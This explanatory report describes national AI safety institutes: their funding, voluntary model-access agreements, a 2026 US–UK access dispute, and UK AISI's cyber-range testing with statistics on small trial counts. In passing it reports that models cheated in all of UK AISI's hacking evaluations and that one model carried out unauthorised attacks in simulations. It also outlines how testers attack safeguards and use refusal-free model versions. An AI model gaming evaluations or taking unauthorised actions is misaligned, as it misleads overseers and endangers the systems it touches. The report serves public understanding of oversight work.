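# What national AI safety institutes do in practice: projects with industry, model testing and standards

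## What AI safety institutes are and what kinds of work they do

An AI safety institute is a government or government-designated body that studies and tests advanced AI for risk. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India followed by early 2025. Most of these institutes are small research offices inside a ministry or a public laboratory. They are best known for testing new AI systems before release. They also help companies close gaps in their safeguards, work on fraud and abuse imagery, run trials in fields such as health care and robotics, release free software, fund outside research and help write standards.

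An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program does well on its training data. Companies that train models are called developers. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify.

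A safeguard is a measure to stop people from using a model for harm. One common safeguard is training the model to refuse requests for help with, say, a nerve agent. Another is a filter, a separate program that screens users' messages and the model's replies. Both are weaker on open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the filter. An evaluation is a structured test of a model. An evaluator might give the model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or attack its safeguards and record how long they take to break. A pre-deployment evaluation is one done before the model is released to the public.

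### Founding and renaming

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI that had started work some months before the summit. It claims on its website to be the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Two trade outlets disagree about when the American institute started. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* gives 2023, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives late 2024. The US government announced the institute in the week of the summit and spent much of 2024 staffing it, which may explain the difference. Japan opened its institute in February 2024. Singapore designated an existing university centre that May, Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November 2024, and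 India announced one in January 2025.

The British and American bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

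In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI; the Canadian institute has the same initials). MeriTalk reported that officials explained the new name as a shift in focus towards innovation and standards. The centre continued testing, and Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, has said that it kept "many of the same functions" across the two administrations.

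Both renamings look more like a change of emphasis than a change in the kind of work, though the British decision to leave out bias does limit that institute's scope. By contrast, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes fairness, privacy and transparency in its definition of AI safety, as well as security. Two institutes that both say they work on safe AI can therefore have rather different remits.

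### Hosts, staff and money

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce. The Japanese institute (J-AISI) is more loosely organised. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency, while the Cabinet Office and a dozen or so ministries set its direction and five public research and technology organisations act as partners. J-AISI calls itself a virtual organisation. It says that its partners follow different information rules and that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil service pay also make hiring harder.

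Headcounts are uncertain. J-AISI had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-timers, and a cabinet plan from December 2025 calls for roughly doubling that. J-AISI's estimates for its peers, the best single set of figures available, are about 60 people at US CAISI, about 200 at UK AISI and about 60 at the EU AI Office. The UK estimate is consistent with DSIT's annual report (2026), which counts over 100 technical staff, excluding the policy and operations teams. The EU estimate looks low, since the European Commission has put the whole AI Office at more than 125.

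Budgets differ even more than staff. The AI Security Institute reports £66m per financial year. The government allotted it £240m in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departmental budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government added another £120m on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Treasury did not specify a period for the £120m, although it spread £23m for an AI economics institute in the same package over three years. Over three years, £120m would add £40m a year, raising the £66m budget by about 60%, while in a single year it would nearly triple the budget.

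US CAISI has far less funding. Congress gave it $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10m loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, brings this year's total to about $15m, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article also reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Obernolte's bill would provide $20m a year, and he has said that the real need is closer to $100m. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills cleared by the House Science Committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

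The American office has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the developer Anthropic, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, announced his departure in July, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that the head of NIST was acting director. In November Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported that the office had no head, was publishing no reports and was more closely tied to the White House.

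| Institute | Host organisation | Founded | Staff | Budget | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | About 200 (Japanese estimate) | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 over an unknown period | None over developers |
| US CAISI | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | About 60 (Japanese estimate) | About $15m in 2026 | None over developers; no authorisation from Congress |
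| J-AISI (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | About 30, with a plan to double | Unknown | None over developers; supports ministries |
| Korean institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Basis in statute; the science ministry enforces the law |
| Singaporean institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | None over developers |
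| Canadian institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Unknown | C$50m over five years, as announced in 2024 | None over developers |
| Indian institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None over developers |
| EU AI Office (a regulator, for comparison) | European Commission | 2024 | About 60 (Japanese estimate) to more than 125 (Commission) | Unknown | Can demand information, evaluate models and order changes; the Commission can fine |

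### What the institutes can and cannot compel

Unlike a regulator, UK AISI cannot order a company to do something or punish it for refusing. It gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and a developer that withdrew from one would break no law. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that binding rules could follow if the voluntary system stopped giving enough protection, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He announced further plans in October, but in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that they contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

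US CAISI's legal position is even weaker. Congress never authorised it, so a hostile administration could abolish it fairly easily. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to heed its findings. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also passes over US CAISI for a central task, developing a classified process for assessing models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump gave this task to the treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the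 National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the federal cybersecurity agency).

The American government can still compel developers to act. Later that June, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use, and it lifted the controls at the end of the month. US CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before the controls took effect. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results had little influence on it. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November 2026 would make reviews before release compulsory, but it would require developers to open their models to the National Security Agency, so even binding rules might not make US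 CAISI a regulator.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, according to the OECD's database entry *인공지능안전연구소* (the institute's Korean name). This protects the institute's existence better than an executive decision would, but it does not by itself give the institute power over companies, and the science ministry enforces the Act. Japan's institute, J-AISI, has a similar supporting role. It plans to give technical help when the Japanese government investigates deepfakes or copyright infringement under Japan's own AI law.

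The EU AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission, is a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the Office to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order it off the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for violations that include refusing access for an evaluation. Refusing UK AISI access carries no fine, though a company that does so risks losing some goodwill and perhaps facing a law later.

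### The International Network

The institutes work together in a group that first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members are governments, and some, including Kenya and Australia, had no institute at that point. India was not a founding member, but the network held its fifth meeting there in February 2026, alongside the country's AI summit.

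At their fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to rename the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The new name fairly describes the members' work together, which is mostly joint test exercises and papers on method.

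### Six kinds of work

No institute spreads its effort evenly. UK AISI puts the testing of leading models first. J-AISI has put much of its effort into guides, working groups with companies and international standards committees, and it still lists an in-house capacity to evaluate the most advanced models among its plans. Across all of them, the work falls into six kinds:

- In model testing, an institute measures what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release, in areas such as hacking or biology.
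- To strengthen safeguards, its staff attack a developer's refusals and filters, report the weak points and help the developer to repair them.
- Harm mitigation projects take aim at one particular harm, such as fraud with cloned voices or AI-made images of child abuse.
- In sector trials, companies in a field such as health care or robotics work with the institute to try out safety tests on realistic uses of AI.
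- Through free software and research grants, an institute equips people outside government, as UK AISI does with its evaluation platform Inspect and more than £15m in grants.
- Standards work means writing guidance and helping to draft formal specifications, for example at the International Organization for Standardization, which organisations can follow and auditors can check them against.

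## How institutes and companies agree to work together

Neither UK AISI nor US CAISI can compel access to unreleased models, so both rely on written agreements with each company. These are usually memorandums of understanding, which set out how two parties intend to cooperate and are normally not legally binding. The American testing agreements began in 2024 as memorandums devoted to model access. US CAISI has also signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the legal agreement US federal laboratories use for joint research with outside parties.

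Companies agreed to give access to their models before most of the paperwork was done. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research company) met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street. The companies eventually agreed to give a British government team early access to their newest models, according to a January 2025 feature that the Russian site PulseHub republished. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment, a year before the government published its memorandum with Anthropic.

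### The British memorandums

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* on 13 February 2025. Only one clause concerns the institute. In it, DSIT and Anthropic agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks. The clause contains no promise of access to models before or after release, and no rule about who may publish the results. Most of the rest is about public services and the economy, including data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models. The government credited its new Sovereign AI unit with the deal, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

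The wording agreed with OpenAI five months later was even looser. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, safety research and work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones, and to exchange technical information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority", set a minimum number of days for access before a release, list the models covered or mention versions without safeguards.

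A separate research memorandum between Google DeepMind and UK AISI does cover publication. Google DeepMind announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and issue joint reports with it. The announcement named three research subjects: monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), the social and emotional effects of AI on users, and simulated work tasks that might help predict effects on jobs. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the chain-of-thought and economic work as initial areas.

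UK AISI and Microsoft announced an agreement in May 2026, but neither announcement includes the agreement's text. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, which is a few sentences long, covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. In Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company offers technical expertise, its experience of running AI systems at scale, and collaborative testing of its own models. It also promises to share what it learns, but doesn't say whether the institute could publish a finding Microsoft disliked.

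The government's memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all voluntary and not legally binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum also says that it creates no financial commitments, and that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company in bids for government contracts. That last clause concerns a real conflict of interest. DSIT hosts the institute that tests Google's models, and in the same memorandum it discusses a government version of Google's Gemini models and priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools.

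In return the companies get expertise that they would struggle to hire. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when the institute was founded, argued that only governments can run tests on national security dangers, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge. Microsoft says much the same about its British and American partners. Some cooperation has a narrower subject or takes another form. UK AISI has a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs, and J-AISI brings companies into working groups.

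### The American testing agreements

The US institute's August 2024 memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic each set out a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, NIST announced. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in collaboration with UK AISI, according to a passage of the announcement that longform.social quotes.

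US CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said these partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the British documents about what companies hand over. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary release refuses dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists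 from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. NIST describes any changes to products as voluntary, so a company that learns of a weakness has no duty under the agreement to fix it.

Under Microsoft's American agreement, the company and NIST also plan to develop more systematic ways of attacking AI systems to expose their failures, with shared datasets and workflows.

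NIST's announcement does not specify who may publish. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reported that Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, had told US CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. This report, from a financial news site, is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the later Euronews report that the office was publishing nothing. If Cairncross gave this order, it did not stop all publication, since in July UK AISI posted a joint assessment with US CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

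### The CRADA with OpenMined

US CAISI signed its CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. OpenMined builds software that lets people run an analysis on data or models without seeing or copying them. In model testing, a developer does not want to hand over its weights and an institute does not want to reveal its secret test questions. The likely attraction of this software is that it might let them run the test without doing either.

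A CRADA is generally a binding contract, and it settles matters that the memorandums leave vague. Under US law, the federal laboratory and the outside party can both contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but only the outside party can contribute money. The agreement allocates rights to any inventions, and the laboratory can keep results confidential for up to five years. But OpenMined does not train leading models, so its CRADA does not give US CAISI early access to any.

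### What the companies have delivered

UK AISI's access to models seems to depend little on how firmly a company has promised it. Anthropic's memorandum has no access clause, yet by November 2025 UK AISI had tested a pre-release snapshot of the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model for unwanted behaviour. It had also published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on corrupting a model's training data. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among the very few organisations that had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic has also committed engineers to work with civil servants on an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant will first help people look for jobs.

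OpenAI has given UK AISI unusually deep access, although its memorandum only describes what the work "may include". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied versions that do not refuse requests and let testers read the chain of thought of the program that monitors conversations for danger.

There is less evidence so far of results from Google DeepMind's firmer promise. Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new leading model, which is consistent with the access clause. The research memorandum is harder to judge. UK AISI did not name Google DeepMind as a research partner in any blog title or summary between the signing and late October 2026, though joint papers may have appeared elsewhere. The same is true of Microsoft since its agreement in May.

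The American memorandums of 2024 produced results quickly. By the end of that year, the US and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. UK AISI had announced in April that the two institutes would test models jointly and share access to them. NIST does not break down its total of more than 40 evaluations by company, so the figure does not show which developers have kept their agreements.

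### The 30-day government review

In the summer of 2026 the White House began to build its own review alongside these agreements. President Trump's June executive order set the 30-day period, and officials met developers in August to finalise the procedure. MeriTalk and teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* place the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, while the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* places them before a broader release. The difference matters outside the US because UK AISI could be one of the partners that have to wait.

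In late June, OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework did not exist yet, although the administration had already asked the company to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI complied and released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners the administration had approved, according to The Journal. In a memo to staff, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). He wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

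The White House has maintained that all of this is voluntary. In July, an official told reporters that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). But two unnamed people told the broadcaster CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations got the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 release at the administration's request, which makes their account fairly credible.

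At the August 4 meeting, officials said they would review only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, which exempts companies such as Meta and Nvidia that work on open models. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people who spoke anonymously about a private meeting. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the procedure. In the same month, a group of senators gave the administration 30 days to explain the standards it used to judge a model too risky to release or export (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

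OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "critical" for its hacking ability, went through the review before release. Altman called it a "productive process" at a G20 meeting in early September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). It is unclear from his remark how long the government had the model or whether OpenAI changed anything because of the review.

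### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Foreign access to American models was already a political matter by then. The National (2026) reported that the export controls of June had required Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". The government lifted the controls within weeks, but Anthropic again limited its next major release to Americans, launching Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a set of approved US organisations. UK AISI had not tested the model, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

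Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, that according to Anthropic "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The US government therefore had some part in deciding who got the model, though Anthropic did not say that anyone had told it to exclude the British.

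Byrne (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request to meet and had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that Politico relied on two anonymous sources, that official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's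 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said only that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The only sources for the request are therefore three unnamed people, but they come from both governments, and nobody has denied it. Its scope is much less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models two days before the Politico story, and some coverage implied that UK AISI had lost access to these as well. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. Astra also complicates the official's claim about "every" model. The British institute tested it before release, which is consistent with a rule that Americans go first but not with a general ban.

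The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan said in a speech in London that Britain had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the speech did not show whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

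*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. But the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had begun by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story, and there may have been no interruption for other models. Asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

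### Voluntary or compulsory access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI has been highly effective, but they see its dependence on the companies' goodwill as a weakness that only legislation could remove. A company can choose which models to share and when. An institute that relies on this access has a reason to be gentle, since it might not get the next model after a damaging report. According to the January 2025 feature on PulseHub, the institute seldom published its results or revealed whether companies had acted on them. UK AISI also has a financial tie to OpenAI, which has given about £5.6m to a research grant programme that the institute runs, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

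There is some evidence against the worry that institutes are too gentle with companies. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, UK AISI published its finding that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute determined to keep OpenAI happy would probably have waited. But this is only one case, and outsiders cannot know how many reports an institute has decided not to write.

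British officials have defended the voluntary system mostly by pointing to its results. De Zoete said "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

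The practical argument for voluntary access is stronger than either statement. Much of what makes UK AISI's tests useful would be hard to write into a law: unfinished snapshots, versions without refusals, readings from internal monitors, and engineers who answer questions during a test. Burges Salmon links such sustained access to more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs. A company under legal compulsion might send only the finished model and the documents the statute lists. It might also send them later, if the duty applied only once the model was on the market.

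It is plausible that legal powers make companies less forthcoming, but nobody has measured the effect. The EU AI Office has been able to compel companies only since August 2026, which is too recent to tell. A government with such powers could still rely on friendly cooperation and use them only when a developer refuses. The American experience suggests that companies cooperate readily when they know the government can take stronger measures. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on request two weeks after the administration had used export controls against Anthropic.

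Compulsion under British law would also have failed to address the cause of the September dispute, because by all accounts the obstacle was the US government. A British statute could put pressure on a developer that wanted British customers, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain. If it had been, it would have faced contradictory demands from Britain and from the United States, where it is based. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mainly propose that UK AISI rely less on early access, rather than that Britain pass a new law. The institute would help British firms that test AI systems win business, and it would take up neglected research, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

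## Testing models before and after release

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to turn a broad concern, such as AI-assisted hacking, into a test that produces a score. Someone then has to decide what to do about the result. One of UK AISI's best-documented tests is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network.

### From a risk to a score

An institute has to choose which models to test and for which dangers. The AI Security Institute said in October 2024 that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability. It also tests some open-weight models, to see how dangerous capabilities spread. Its tests cover hacking, chemistry, biology, the ability to act independently and the strength of safeguards. Hacking is easier to test than most of these, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice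 network worked, while nobody can safely check a model's instructions for making a pathogen in the same way.

For an unreleased model, the developer then provides access, often with the safeguards switched off.

UK AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has had to keep making the tasks harder. It began with questions in a chat window and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

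These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company links dozens of steps. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses) with about 20 machines in four sections. The AI starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database by mapping the network, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

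The model takes the test as an agent, which means it can act as well as answer. It writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. It works on an isolated virtual computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that includes standard security tools, with some extra hacking software installed. Each attempt can use up to 100m tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. That is more than a model can process at once, so the software running the test periodically replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary.

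The token limit strongly affects the score. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100m tokens, and UK AISI expects it would have done better with more. An intelligence agency with a larger budget might therefore get further than the testers did.

UK AISI allows models only 2.5m tokens on its collection of shorter hacking tasks. It explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this limit understates what models can do but keeps results comparable over time. It measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated from these tasks that the length of task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. The collection is now close to the limit of what it can measure,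 because only six tasks would take an expert more than eight hours and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit.

UK AISI scores models on The Last Ones by the average number of steps they complete and the number of attempts in which they finish the whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and became the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

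Automatic scoring is not enough, because a model can score highly without solving the problem in the intended way. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Staff therefore have to read what the agent did, or search the records with software such as Inspect Scout, one of the institute's free tools.

### What ten attempts can show

In May 2026 UK AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best AI can do. The two completion counts are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be right.

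Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of finishing the attack, and that its attempts do not affect one another. The probability of exactly k completions in n attempts is then:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values of p that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. The standard exact method excludes a value of p if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low.

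If a model completes 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would complete three or more attempts in only about 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer equally rarely. For 6 completions in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so both results are compatible with any true rate between 26% and 65%.

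Two overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, so a direct comparison is better. Fisher's exact test assumes that the two versions are equally capable and that the nine completions fell at random among the 20 attempts. A gap of three or more completions, in either direction, would then arise by chance about 37% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To meet that threshold, the newer version would have had to finish in at least 9 of its 10 attempts.

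If the true rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 100m tokens per attempt, one comparison could take around 9bn tokens, which helps to explain why UK AISI stops at ten attempts.

The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never did. This is further evidence that the newer version is stronger, although if the earlier version also had ten attempts, the difference is not significant by itself either (about 21% by the same test). The average number of steps completed is more informative than the count of completions, because it distinguishes an agent that failed at step 30 from one that failed at step 3. The newer version is probably better, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it is twice as good.

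### Who acts on the result

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-run company because no staff or software defend the network and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it plans to add active defences to future ranges.

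Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence that it could not attack industrial controls.

The developer makes the most immediate decisions. If it gets the results before release, it can delay the model, strengthen the safeguards or limit who can use it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, which could use it to find and fix software weaknesses. UK AISI did not claim a part in that decision when it published the April results, and Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model regardless of those results.

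UK AISI tracks models' hacking ability so that officials can prepare for it. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, which publishes advice to businesses. The advice that accompanied the Mythos Preview results was deliberately basic and covered installing security updates, controlling who has access to systems and keeping comprehensive logs. Ministers could also use such results to argue for a new law or more money for defence, although one score on a simulated network would be a weak basis for either.

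The public may not hear about a test. Between December 2024 and November 2025, UK AISI did not name any model it had tested in the titles and summaries on its blog, although it was testing models throughout. It has named them much more often since April 2026.

An evaluation measures a model, but it reduces the danger only if a developer, an official or a company that might be attacked acts on the result. Harm mitigation projects, by contrast, are meant to produce something that reduces harm directly, such as a tool that makes fraud harder by detecting cloned voices.

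### Tests after release

Institutes also test models that are already public. This is often the only way to examine Chinese models, whose developers have no known access agreements with the British or American institutes. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so the test results mainly help defenders, buyers and officials who want to know how far behind Chinese companies are.

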